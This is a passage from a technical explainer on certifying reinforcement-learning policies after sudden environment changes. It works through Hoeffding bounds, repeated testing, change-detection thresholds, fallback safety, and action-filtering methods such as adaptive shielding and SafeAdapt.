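
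n ≥ (1 + w_max)² ln(2/α) / (2Δ²)

The table applies this to the two candidates after the swap. It covers the original task, with one choice per episode, and a longer task with ten choices per episode and the same gain.

| Candidate | Choices per episode | Gain | Largest weight | Direct episodes per policy | Weighted fallback episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 740 | 1,150 |
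| "Always B" | 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 184 | 415 |
| Replacement | 10 | 0.1 | 58 | 740 | 635,000 |
| "Always B" | 10 | 0.2 | 1,024 | 184 | 48 million |

With a single choice, weighting adds little to the number of episodes required, and the same episodes can be used for both policies. The number required becomes impractical with ten choices, although much less so for the replacement policy because it stays closer to the fallback.

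The program can do better by estimating the difference within each episode, as the original safety test did. For the replacement, each success with B contributes +0.5 to the estimated gain and each success with A contributes −0.5. These numbers span a range of 1, so under Hoeffding's inequality the replacement needs about 150 fallback episodes to pass with an observed gain of 0.1. But the observed gain will fall short of the true gain about half the time, so the program should plan for about 300 episodes to give the replacement a 90% chance of passing.

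Hoeffding's inequality gives needlessly wide bounds when large weights are possible but rare. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, describe a trial that gives a new treatment to one patient in five, but to only one in a thousand within a small high-risk group. To evaluate giving it to everyone, most treated patients get a weight of 5, while a treated high-risk patient gets 1,000. A bound that scales with the largest weight would be 200 times as wide as one that scales with a weight of 5, and would need 40,000 times as much data to reach the same width. The variance depends on the average squared weight, which is about 15 if the high-risk group makes up 1% of patients, compared with 5 without the group. The paper's bounds depend on the observed variance and don't require knowing the largest weight in advance.

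The same idea helps with the ten-choice task. The replacement's average squared weight is about 9, so a bound that depended only on the variance would need roughly 2,500 episodes instead of 635,000. A real bound needs more, because it must also allow for large weights that have not appeared yet.

The choice of bound also affected how many episodes were needed in practice. In a simulation where an underpowered car has to climb a hill, Thomas and colleagues certified an improvement from 900 episodes using a bound that makes no false assumptions. Restricting the early search to blends with the old policy reduced this to 400. With a bootstrap bound, whose error rate is only approximately right, they needed as few as 50.

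### Testing more than once

A program is likely to try again if its candidate policy fails. If each test can err with probability δ, the probability of at least one error in k tests can be as high as kδ. The limit of 2δ that Thomas and colleagues give for any number of rounds is correct only for up to two. Ten independent tests with δ = 5% would approve at least one bad policy up to 40% of the time.

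Their repeated algorithm, Daedalus, empties its test set only after it accepts a policy. After a failed test, it adds new episodes to the old ones and tests again. Repeated testing raises the error rate even if the candidate stays the same. For a candidate exactly as good as the fallback, ten evenly spaced t-tests at 5% wrongly find an improvement about 17% of the time, and endless testing is certain to find one eventually. Anscombe called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", and statisticians have warned about it since the 1940s, according to Ramdas and colleagues.

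Dividing the error allowance in advance solves the problem. For example, the program can give the k-th test an allowance of α/(k(k + 1)), so that the allowances total at most α however many tests there are. At α = 0.05, the first test gets 2.5% and the tenth about 0.05%. The amount of data required grows only with the logarithm of the allowance's reciprocal. If the replacement's difference is estimated within each episode, an observed gain of 0.1 would need about 184 episodes in the first test and about 385 in the tenth.

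The alternative is a test that remains valid however often the program checks the results. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use confidence sequences as their bounds, so the program can update them after every episode and deploy the candidate as soon as it is clearly better. They credit Karampatziakis and colleagues with naming this practice "gated deployment". *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) builds such sequences from bets and reports that they are fairly close in width to intervals that are valid only for large samples or at a single sample size.

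In the example, a gambler who starts with 1 can bet that the replacement beats the coin toss. After the swap, the best bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.29 when B succeeds and by 0.71 when A succeeds, and leaves it unchanged after a failure. If the replacement is no better than the coin toss, the probability that the money ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. With the true success rates, the money grows by about 2.9% per episode and reaches 20 after about 105 episodes on average. Splitting the money over four bets that include the best one adds at most about 48 episodes. Each new candidate needs its own gambler and its own share of the error allowance.

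Even with bounds that are valid at every stopping time, the program still needs a change detector so that it can start a new record after another jump. Waudby-Smith and colleagues allow a policy's value to vary, but their confidence sequences then cover its *average* value over the record so far. After a jump, a candidate policy can have a good average value but perform poorly in the current environment.

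*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the bias that comes from choosing among candidates on the same data. The candidates are versions of a single new policy that differ only in a cap on how much more likely an action may be than under the safe policy. The search starts with the strictest cap and loosens it only while the estimated risk, plus a safety margin, stays within the limit. This controls the expected harm, averaged over possible data sets. That guarantee is weaker than a certificate, which limits the probability of deploying a worse policy.

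### When the change has damaged the fallback

The procedure relies on the fallback while it collects new data, but a jump can make the fallback unsafe too. Suppose A's success rate falls from 90% to 50% and B's from 50% to 10%. The coin toss now succeeds only 30% of the time, so the alarm switches the program from a 50% policy to a 30% one. The original comparison still holds, since "always A" remains 0.2 better than the fallback. Approving "always A" again would take about 150 fallback episodes, with about 30 fewer successes than "always A" would have had. The new certificate would show only that "always A" is no worse than a policy that fails 70% of the time.

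A certificate that only compares two policies is therefore not enough after a serious change. The program also needs a minimum acceptable performance, and it can check the fallback against this minimum without importance weighting. With a minimum of 60%, an e-detector with a run length of 1,000 would take about 38 episodes to detect a fallback that succeeds only 30% of the time, according to the delay law. Confirming that the fallback's true success rate is above 60% takes longer. If it succeeds in 70% of the recorded episodes, this takes about 150 episodes using Hoeffding's inequality.

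Prinster and colleagues' method has the same difficulty, because it requires a reference policy that is known to be safe and an environment that stays fixed. After a jump, someone would have to collect new calibration data and check the reference policy again. A second fallback is most useful if it doesn't depend on whatever has changed, such as switching a machine off or handing control to a person. Some tasks have no such option. For example, a patient who needs insulin can't go without a dose. If every available policy is unsafe in the new environment, a statistical test can reveal this but can't supply a safe policy.

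### When an earlier environment returns

A certificate covers one policy in one environment. If that exact environment returns, a certificate that was correct before is correct again, and reusing it adds no sampling error. However, the program must first recognize the environment. If it misidentifies the environment with probability at most ε, the old policy is worse than the fallback with probability at most α + ε.

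Recognizing the environment can be very quick when there are few possibilities. If it can only be the original one or the one with swapped success rates, the coin toss provides about 0.44 units of evidence per episode, so reaching 20-to-1 evidence takes about 7 episodes. Testing "always A" from scratch would take about 150 episodes.

This shortcut is safe only if the list of possible environments is complete. Otherwise the program may, like MBCD, restore a policy in an environment that only resembles the old one. To restore the policy safely in that case, the program would have to show that the remaining difference is too small to reverse the comparison with the fallback, which generally takes about as much data as a new test. The old policy is still a good first candidate because the program can test it without a search, leaving all the new data for the test. The program can also give that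 test the largest share of the error allowance.

### Certifying from a model of the fault

Nguyen and Huynh's two-stage method certifies policies from far fewer real trials by relying on a model of what may have changed. In their setting, a robot may have a dormant fault in one motor. Before it knows its next task, the robot must prepare a policy for every candidate task and decide whether each policy is good enough.

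In the diagnostic stage, the program sends a short pulse to one motor at a time. It compares the robot's response with two predictions, one for a healthy motor and one for a motor with a known fault, and updates the probability that each motor is the damaged one. The size of the response also shows how much strength the motor has left. An "evidence gate" lets the program use this information only if the response is more probable with the fault than without it, so that random variation in a healthy motor doesn't look like a precise measurement of damage.

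If the first stage raises an alarm, the recovery stage uses a few more trials to refine the estimate. The program then strengthens its commands to the weak motor and predicts the return with 12 learned models of the robot, over all the faults it still considers possible. From the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these predictions, it calculates the lower bound

L = μ − σ√((1 − α)/α)

At the nominal error level of α = 0.10, L is three standard deviations below the mean predicted return. The program deploys the policy if L is at least 0.85, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Otherwise it abstains and runs a fallback. For example, a mean predicted return of 0.95 with σ = 0.02 gives L = 0.89, so the program deploys the policy. With σ = 0.05, L is 0.80 and the program abstains.

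Nguyen and Huynh tested this on four simulated robots whose faulty motor kept 35% of its strength, with at most two recovery trials. The method detected 75.6% of the faults, with an average delay of 14.9 rounds, or about three probes, since the program could probe once every five rounds. The seven comparison methods detected 32 to 60% of the faults and took 17 to 21 rounds. The detection rate depended heavily on the number of motors to check. It was 98.5% for a one-legged hopper with two candidate motors, but only 16.5% for a humanoid with 16, where the program typically had time for about five probes before the next task.

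The actual return fell below the certified bound L 15.4% of the time, more than the allowed 10%. The comparison methods had rates of 16.7% to 21.1%. The formula for L is valid for any distribution with the given mean and standard deviation, so the predicted means or standard deviations must often have been wrong. If they had been correct and returns had followed a bell curve, the return would have fallen below L only about 0.1% of the time.

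In a separate test on simulated two-legged walkers, with fault strengths absent from the calibration data, the program abstained on 64% of tasks with the evidence gate and 15% without it. The violation rate was 0.267 with the gate and 0.293 without it. Whether the gate made deployed policies more reliable depends on how the violation rate was calculated. If it is a share of deployed policies, the gate made them slightly more reliable. If it is a share of all tasks, about 74% of deployed policies fell short of their bound with the gate, compared with 35% without it.

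The guarantee covers the return that the models predict, and it applies to the real return only if the models are calibrated, meaning that outcomes they assign a 10% probability happen about 10% of the time. Nguyen and Huynh state this condition, and their further experiments show how it fails. The method assumes that at most one motor has changed and that a motor's response weakens in proportion to its lost strength. In the walkers, however, the measured loss levelled off for severe faults and was hard to distinguish from noise for mild ones. The method used a single noise level throughout, so its estimates could be precise but wrong. In another simulation, errors in the model of the healthy system did the most damage.

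Abstaining wasn't necessarily safe either. In the robot experiments, the fallback was the original policy with no correction for the fault, and the program did not require a lower bound on that policy's return.

The safety test needs no model of the fault, but it needs at least dozens and often hundreds of episodes from the changed environment. A program can combine the two approaches by using the fault estimate to propose a corrected policy within a few trials, then treating that policy as a candidate until there are enough real episodes for the safety test.

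## Choosing thresholds and limiting harm before the alarm

The detection delay, the false-alarm rate and the error rate of the safety test determine how often a program runs a policy that is worse than its fallback. A single formula can combine all three, and a similar one gives the best alarm threshold. No threshold can prevent the first bad episodes after a jump, so some methods restrict the program's actions at all times instead of waiting for an alarm.

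### How often the running policy is worse than the fallback

Suppose the environment changes once every L episodes and the detector takes d episodes on average to raise an alarm. Someone picks one episode at random from a long run. The policy running in that episode can be worse than the fallback for any of these reasons:

- The episode falls between a change and its alarm. Such episodes make up a share d/L of the total.
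- The program tested the policy on valid data, but the test gave the wrong answer. This has probability at most α.
- The program misjudged when the change happened, so old episodes got into the test data. Call the probability of this ε.

The fallback cannot be worse than itself, so episodes that run it add nothing. The total is therefore

Pr(policy is worse than the fallback) ≤ d/L + α + ε

Here α has to cover every test between one change and the next, including those after a false alarm. The formula also assumes the length of a stable stretch doesn't depend on whether the certificate is right. If the current policy's outcomes cannot reveal a change, d is the length of the whole stretch.

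With L = 10,000, d = 27, α = 5% and ε = 1%, the bound is about 6.3%. Detection delay contributes only 0.27 percentage points of this, and would contribute as much as α only if changes came every 540 episodes.

The α term overstates the likely harm, because most policies that wrongly pass a test are barely worse than the fallback. After the swap of success rates, "always A" is 0.2 worse than the coin toss. With 300 fallback episodes from the new environment, it would pass a Hoeffding test at α = 5% less than once in ten million tries. When a change goes undetected, the policy keeps running without a new test, so it can be far worse than the fallback.

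The bound is an average over time and does not limit the risk at any particular moment. In the first episode after the swap, the program runs "always A" with certainty because the record cannot yet show that anything has changed. For a run length of 940,000, the best choice found below, the CUSUM threshold is 13.75 and each failure adds 1.61. If the score starts at zero, the alarm takes at least nine episodes, even if all of them fail. The policy is worse than the fallback in all nine of those episodes, although the long-run bound is 6.3%.

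### The best average run length

A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. To balance the two, let c_d be the loss per undetected episode and c_f the loss per episode on the fallback after a false alarm. If each false alarm leads to n episodes on the fallback, the average loss per episode is

c_d × log A / (D × L) + c_f × n / A

The first term uses the delay law, with one delay of log A / D in every L episodes. The second spreads the cost of one false alarm over the A episodes between false alarms. Setting the derivative with respect to A to zero gives

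c_d / (D × L × A) = c_f × n / A²

and therefore

A = n × D × L × c_f / c_d

In the running example, both losses are 0.2 successes per episode. Re-certifying "always A" takes about 184 fallback episodes with a 2.5% error allowance for the first test. With L = 10,000 and D = 0.51, the best run length is about 940,000 episodes and the delay is about 27 episodes.

| Run length A | Delay | Successes lost to delay per 10,000 episodes | Successes lost to false alarms |
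|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 2.7 | 368 |
| 94,000 | 22 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| 940,000 | 27 | 5.4 | 0.4 |
| 9,400,000 | 31 | 6.3 | 0.04 |

Setting A too high is safer than setting it too low. A run length ten times the best value raises the total loss by about 9%, while one-tenth of the best value raises it by about 45%. At the best value, delay adds log A times as much loss as false alarms, or about 14 times here, because a small increase in delay is enough to make false alarms very rare.

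Statisticians have chosen control-chart settings by cost for decades. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) traces the practice to a cost model that Duncan published in 1956 and a unified version that Lorenzen and Vance published in 1986. For tests that use a prior on the change time, *Delay-Penalty Comparison for Sequential Testing and Quickest Detection in State-Dependent Diffusion Models* (2026) proves that raising the penalty for delay never makes the best alarm come later in any run, but increases the probability of a false alarm.

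The 27-episode detection delay is short compared with the time needed to certify a new policy. The replacement policy, which picks B three times in four, succeeds 80% of the time after the swap, so its gain over the fallback is only 0.1. Confirming that gain by running both policies and comparing separate bounds takes about 740 episodes per policy. The 740 fallback episodes produce 74 fewer successes than the replacement would have, while the detection delay loses only 5.4. Estimating the difference within each fallback episode reduces the requirement to about 300 episodes, which still means 30 fewer successes. A more efficient safety test would therefore save more successes than a faster detector.

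This result is favourable partly because the fall is large and the detector is given the success rates before and after it. For the test of only whether the policy has fallen below 70%, D is 0.087 and the same calculation gives a delay of about 140 episodes. For a fall from 60% to 50%, the delay is more than 500 episodes. The calculation also assumes that the change affects the running policy's outcomes and does not harm the fallback. It leaves out the cost of the test itself, whereas Nguyen and Huynh include the cost of diagnostic trials in the quantity they try to minimize.

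It also treats every change as harmful. If the detector reacts to a harmless change, the program spends 184 episodes on the fallback unnecessarily and loses about 37 successes. Raising the threshold only delays this. Harmless changes may be common. In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. On average, the controller could handle changes in mass. In many settings, the cart moved very differently than in training, but the pole stayed well within its safe range.

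The example gives both kinds of loss the same weight. If an undetected episode were 100 times as harmful as an episode on the fallback, the best run length would drop to 9,400, but the delay would drop only from 27 episodes to 18. The delay depends on the logarithm of A, so even a very large change in the weights can't bring it close to zero.

### When changes come too often

A program needs n episodes from the new environment to certify a policy. If changes strike at random, once every L episodes on average, the chance that the last n episodes contain no change is about

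e^(−n/L)

This is also the largest share of the time that the program can hold a certificate based entirely on current data. The table leaves out the detection delay and uses n = 300 fallback episodes, which give the replacement about a 90% chance of passing the more efficient test.

| Average episodes between changes | Largest share of time with a current certificate |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 97% |
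| 1,000 | 74% |
| 300 | 37% |
| 100 | 5% |

The longer task with ten choices per episode needs about 635,000 weighted fallback episodes. If the environment changes every 10,000 episodes, the program would in practice never receive a certificate.

Certifying can stop being worthwhile even while it is still possible. Suppose the swaps are evenly spaced and the program certifies whichever single action is currently better. It gains 0.2 successes per episode over the fallback once the policy is certified, and loses 0.2 per episode between the next swap and its alarm. The gains exceed the losses only if

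L > n + 2d

With n = 300 and the best threshold, this requires about 350 episodes between changes. If changes come more often, the program does better by staying on the fallback.

Frequent changes also make the detector less reliable when it has to estimate the old success rate from the record. *Detection Augmented Bandit Procedures for Piecewise Stationary MABs* (2025) points out that a false or late alarm can leave too few observations to detect the next change. Gerogiannis and colleagues exclude this case from their regret bound for DAL by requiring enough time between changes.

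### Filtering actions as the dynamics change

Protection that works before an alarm has to act on individual decisions. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, filter a robot's actions using a model that adapts to hidden properties such as friction and mass. The model predicts the next state as a weighted sum of functions that neural networks have learned in advance:

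predicted next state = b₁g₁(s, a) + b₂g₂(s, a) + …

The program keeps the functions g fixed and refits only the weights b to recent observations, which takes little computation. It also gives these weights to the policy as inputs.

1. If the robot is too far from every hazard to reach one in a single step, let the policy act freely.
2. Otherwise, draw several possible actions from the policy and predict where each would lead.
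3. Subtract a margin for prediction error from each predicted distance to a hazard.
4. Choose at random among the actions with the best remaining distances. If no action is predicted to be safe, take the least dangerous one.

Suppose the prediction error exceeds its allowance in at most a share δ of steps, and in a share e of steps no action passes the filter. Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is then at most

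δ + e(1 − δ)

With δ = 2% and e = 10%, the limit is 11.8%. If some action always passes, the limit is 2%. The proof counts every step without a passing action as unsafe, so we learn little from the limit about environments where the robot is often trapped.

The error allowance comes from adaptive conformal prediction, a method that widens the margin after each prediction error that exceeds it and narrows it slightly after each one that does not. Lin and colleagues use the same method for their safety monitor and state its guarantee. Over T steps, the share of misses differs from the target δ by at most

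(max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (γT)

where δ₁ is the starting miss rate and γ sets how fast the margin adapts. The guarantee needs no assumption about how the data change, but it is weak over short periods. With δ = δ₁ = 2% and γ = 0.01, it allows a miss at every one of the first 99 steps, and after 1,000 steps it still allows a miss rate of nearly 12%. The margin widens only after the predictions have already gone wrong, so after a jump the robot is least protected when it most needs the margin.

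Kwon and colleagues assume that the hidden properties stay fixed within an episode. The properties may jump between episodes, but for the first 100 steps of each episode the program only collects data for the margin and does not yet apply it. If the properties jumped mid-episode, the program would fit the weights and the margin to a mixture of old and new data. A jump that the functions g cannot represent, such as a broken sensor, could make the predictions wrong for as long as it lasts.

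The experiments used two simulated robots on four tasks, with three training runs per method. In training, Kwon and colleagues multiplied the physical properties by random factors between 0.3 and 1.7. For the harder tests, they used factors from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5 and added obstacles. They report that the filter, combined with a training penalty on dangerous actions, gave a good balance of reward and safety in these harder tests. The filter's full check ran in 7 to 29% of steps, and the combination increased computing time per episode by 5 to 45%.

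The training results are more mixed. On one task, combining the filter with the training penalty reduced the share of unsafe steps from 13.4% to between 2.0% and 4.3%, depending on how many actions the filter considered. The penalty alone reduced it to 2.2%, so the filter added little. On another task, the share was 3.4% with neither protection and 3.4% to 3.8% with both. Kwon and colleagues warn of false confidence when conditions fall outside the model or the data behind it, and recommend the filter as one layer of protection among several.

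### Keeping updates inside a certified region

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) restricts how a policy may change when it learns a new task, so it needs no filter while the policy runs. It starts from a neural network that behaves safely in a known environment and a rule that marks which actions could lead directly to an unsafe state. An engineer can often write such a rule, for example "next to a hole, do not step towards it", without knowing the exact transition probabilities.

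The program lists every state with at least one unsafe action. It then searches for the largest box around the network's current parameters in which every network picks a safe action in all of these states. To check a whole box at once, it calculates lower and upper limits on the network's outputs for all parameters in the box. The policy then trains on the new task as usual, except that after each update the program moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

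The check relies on the fact that if M actions are safe in some state and the network gives them a combined probability above M/(M + 1), the most probable action must be safe. This is because at least one safe action then has a probability above 1/(M + 1), while all the unsafe actions together have less than that. With three safe actions out of four, a combined probability above 75% is enough.

This guarantee has no error rate, unlike a statistical certificate. It requires a finite set of states and actions, a correct rule, a safe action in every listed state, and a policy that always takes its most probable action. It does not ensure that the box contains a good policy for the new task.

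Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on small grid worlds, with ten training runs per method. In Frozen Lake, the program has to reach a goal without falling into holes, and the new task moves the holes. Every method learned to solve the new task, but the results differed when they put the policies back in the old one.

| Method | Dangerous states handled safely | Safe runs in the old task |
|---|---|---|
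| Ordinary training | 88% | 10% |
| Training with a penalty for forgetting | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% |

In the other world, where the program collects apples and avoids poisoned ones, SafeAdapt earned the same reward on the new task as ordinary training. Both of the other methods acted safely in 93% of the dangerous states but never collected a poisoned apple in the old task. On the largest Frozen Lake map (8×8), SafeAdapt did slightly worse on the new task than unrestricted training.

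These guarantees cover only the old environment. The rule doesn't mark the holes in the new task, so the certificate doesn't prevent the policy from entering them. The restriction can even do harm after a jump. If a state has only two actions, A and B, and the old rule marks B as unsafe, every network in the box chooses A there. If the jump makes A dangerous, the box prevents the policy from learning to avoid it. The experiments largely avoid this conflict because the policy's inputs include the task's identity in Frozen Lake and the positions of the apples in the other world, but an unannounced jump provides no such input.

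SafeAdapt is most useful when an old environment is likely to return, because it keeps the policy safe there without another test. It does not address how the program should learn about new dangers.

### Tightening limits before a predicted change

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* describes a method meant to act before the environment changes. One neural network summarizes recent steps as a list of numbers describing current conditions, such as how dense and aggressive the traffic is. Another forecasts this list ten updates ahead. The distance between the current list and the forecast is the "adaptation demand".

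The program compares this demand with a capacity estimated from earlier changes. It collects the changes after which the rate of safety violations stayed below a set limit over the recovery period, and takes a high quantile of their sizes as the capacity. The ratio

r = predicted demand / capacity

then sets how much risk an action may carry:

risk limit = normal limit − λ × max(0, r − 1)

where λ controls how strongly the program reacts. If the policy proposes an action above the limit, the program substitutes the least risky permitted action. If no action is permitted, it uses a cautious fallback. In one version, it also penalizes risky actions during training when r exceeds 1.

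The capacity estimate includes only the changes from which the program recovered, so it does not account for how often changes of the same size went badly. If the program recovered from ten large changes and failed to recover from ninety, the ten would still raise the estimated capacity. The paper describes the capacity as an operational threshold, and its guarantees depend on accurate risk estimates.

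The forecast cannot anticipate a jump that comes without warning. Before the jump, the recent steps look normal, so r stays low and the program does not tighten the limit. Once data from the new environment arrive, the forecast may start to move, but by then the method is only reacting to the change. The method also has no counterpart to the average run length, so nobody knows how often it would tighten the limit needlessly.

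The main experiment simulated a car merging onto a highway, with ten runs of 20,000 steps for each version. The traffic conditions had a 50% chance of switching at every step.

| Version | Violations in the first 1,000 steps after a switch | Violations 3,000 to 5,000 steps after it |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Training penalty only | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Action filter only | 5.1% | 3.1% |
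| Both | 4.4% | 4.0% |

The filter and the penalty reduced violations in fast-changing traffic, but these results don't establish that the car recovers faster from a jump, because each window of 1,000 steps contains about 500 further switches. The paper acknowledges this in general terms. Without protection, violations were no more common soon after a switch than thousands of steps later, so there was no visible burst for the method to prevent. Even in the slowest setting tested, conditions switched about once every 100 steps. The paper does not fully analyse driving performance, so it is unclear how much the added caution reduces it.

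### Detection or permanent caution

The most cautious program never leaves its fallback. In the running example, it gets 0.2 fewer successes per episode than the best policy, or 2,000 fewer over 10,000 episodes. A program that detects the swap after 27 episodes and certifies "always B" after another 300 loses only about 70 successes, even though it runs a bad policy until it detects the swap.

With the threshold adjusted for the harm a bad episode can do, permanent caution becomes the better choice when a single undetected episode does more damage than losing about 110 successes. An advertising program will rarely do that much damage in one episode, but a program that sets insulin doses could do it with one severe overdose.

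Action filters are a compromise, since they intervene in some steps and leave the rest to the policy. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula for what this costs. If the filter intervenes with probability at most q at each step and each intervention changes the reward by at most m, the expected return changes by at most

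q × m / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With q = 10%, m = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 2, on a task where the return can reach 100. The formula assumes that an intervention affects only the reward at that step. In practice, a different action usually leads to different later states, so the true cost can be higher.

Tomashevskiy's filter starts with a total safety budget for the episode and divides what is left by the number of remaining steps. The result caps the predicted risk of the next action, and the filter lowers this cap further in dense or fast-changing traffic. The budget per step shrinks only when an action turns out to be riskier than predicted and exceeds its limit, which may happen after a jump. The filter would then become stricter, but only after the program had taken those risks.

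In four simulated driving tasks, this filter reduced the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. It helped most when traffic conditions did not change, cutting the rate from 7.5% to 0.15%. Under the strongest changes, it cut the rate from 8.2% to 1.0%. Much of the benefit therefore came from correcting a policy that already drove badly in familiar traffic. With the filter, collisions were still almost seven times as common under the strongest changes as under none. The theory also assumes that a safe enough action is always available, but a jump can leave the policy without one.

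The total harm from an undetected change is the harm per episode, which a filter reduces, multiplied by the number of episodes before the alarm, which a detector reduces. A filter that halves the harm per episode halves the total. To get the same reduction from an earlier alarm, the program would have to lower the run length from 940,000 to about 970, and false alarms would then keep it on the fallback about 16% of the time. A filter is therefore the more effective addition when a single episode can do serious damage, provided that the filter's own model remains accurate after the change.

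A policy chooses different actions with a filter than without one, so a certificate for one version does not cover the other. If the filter keeps adapting during the test, the tested policy changes too, so the program should either freeze the filter's settings until the test ends or use a test that allows for the changes. The detector can also use the filter's activation rate, which Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting. A sudden rise in that rate may reveal an environment change before the returns do.
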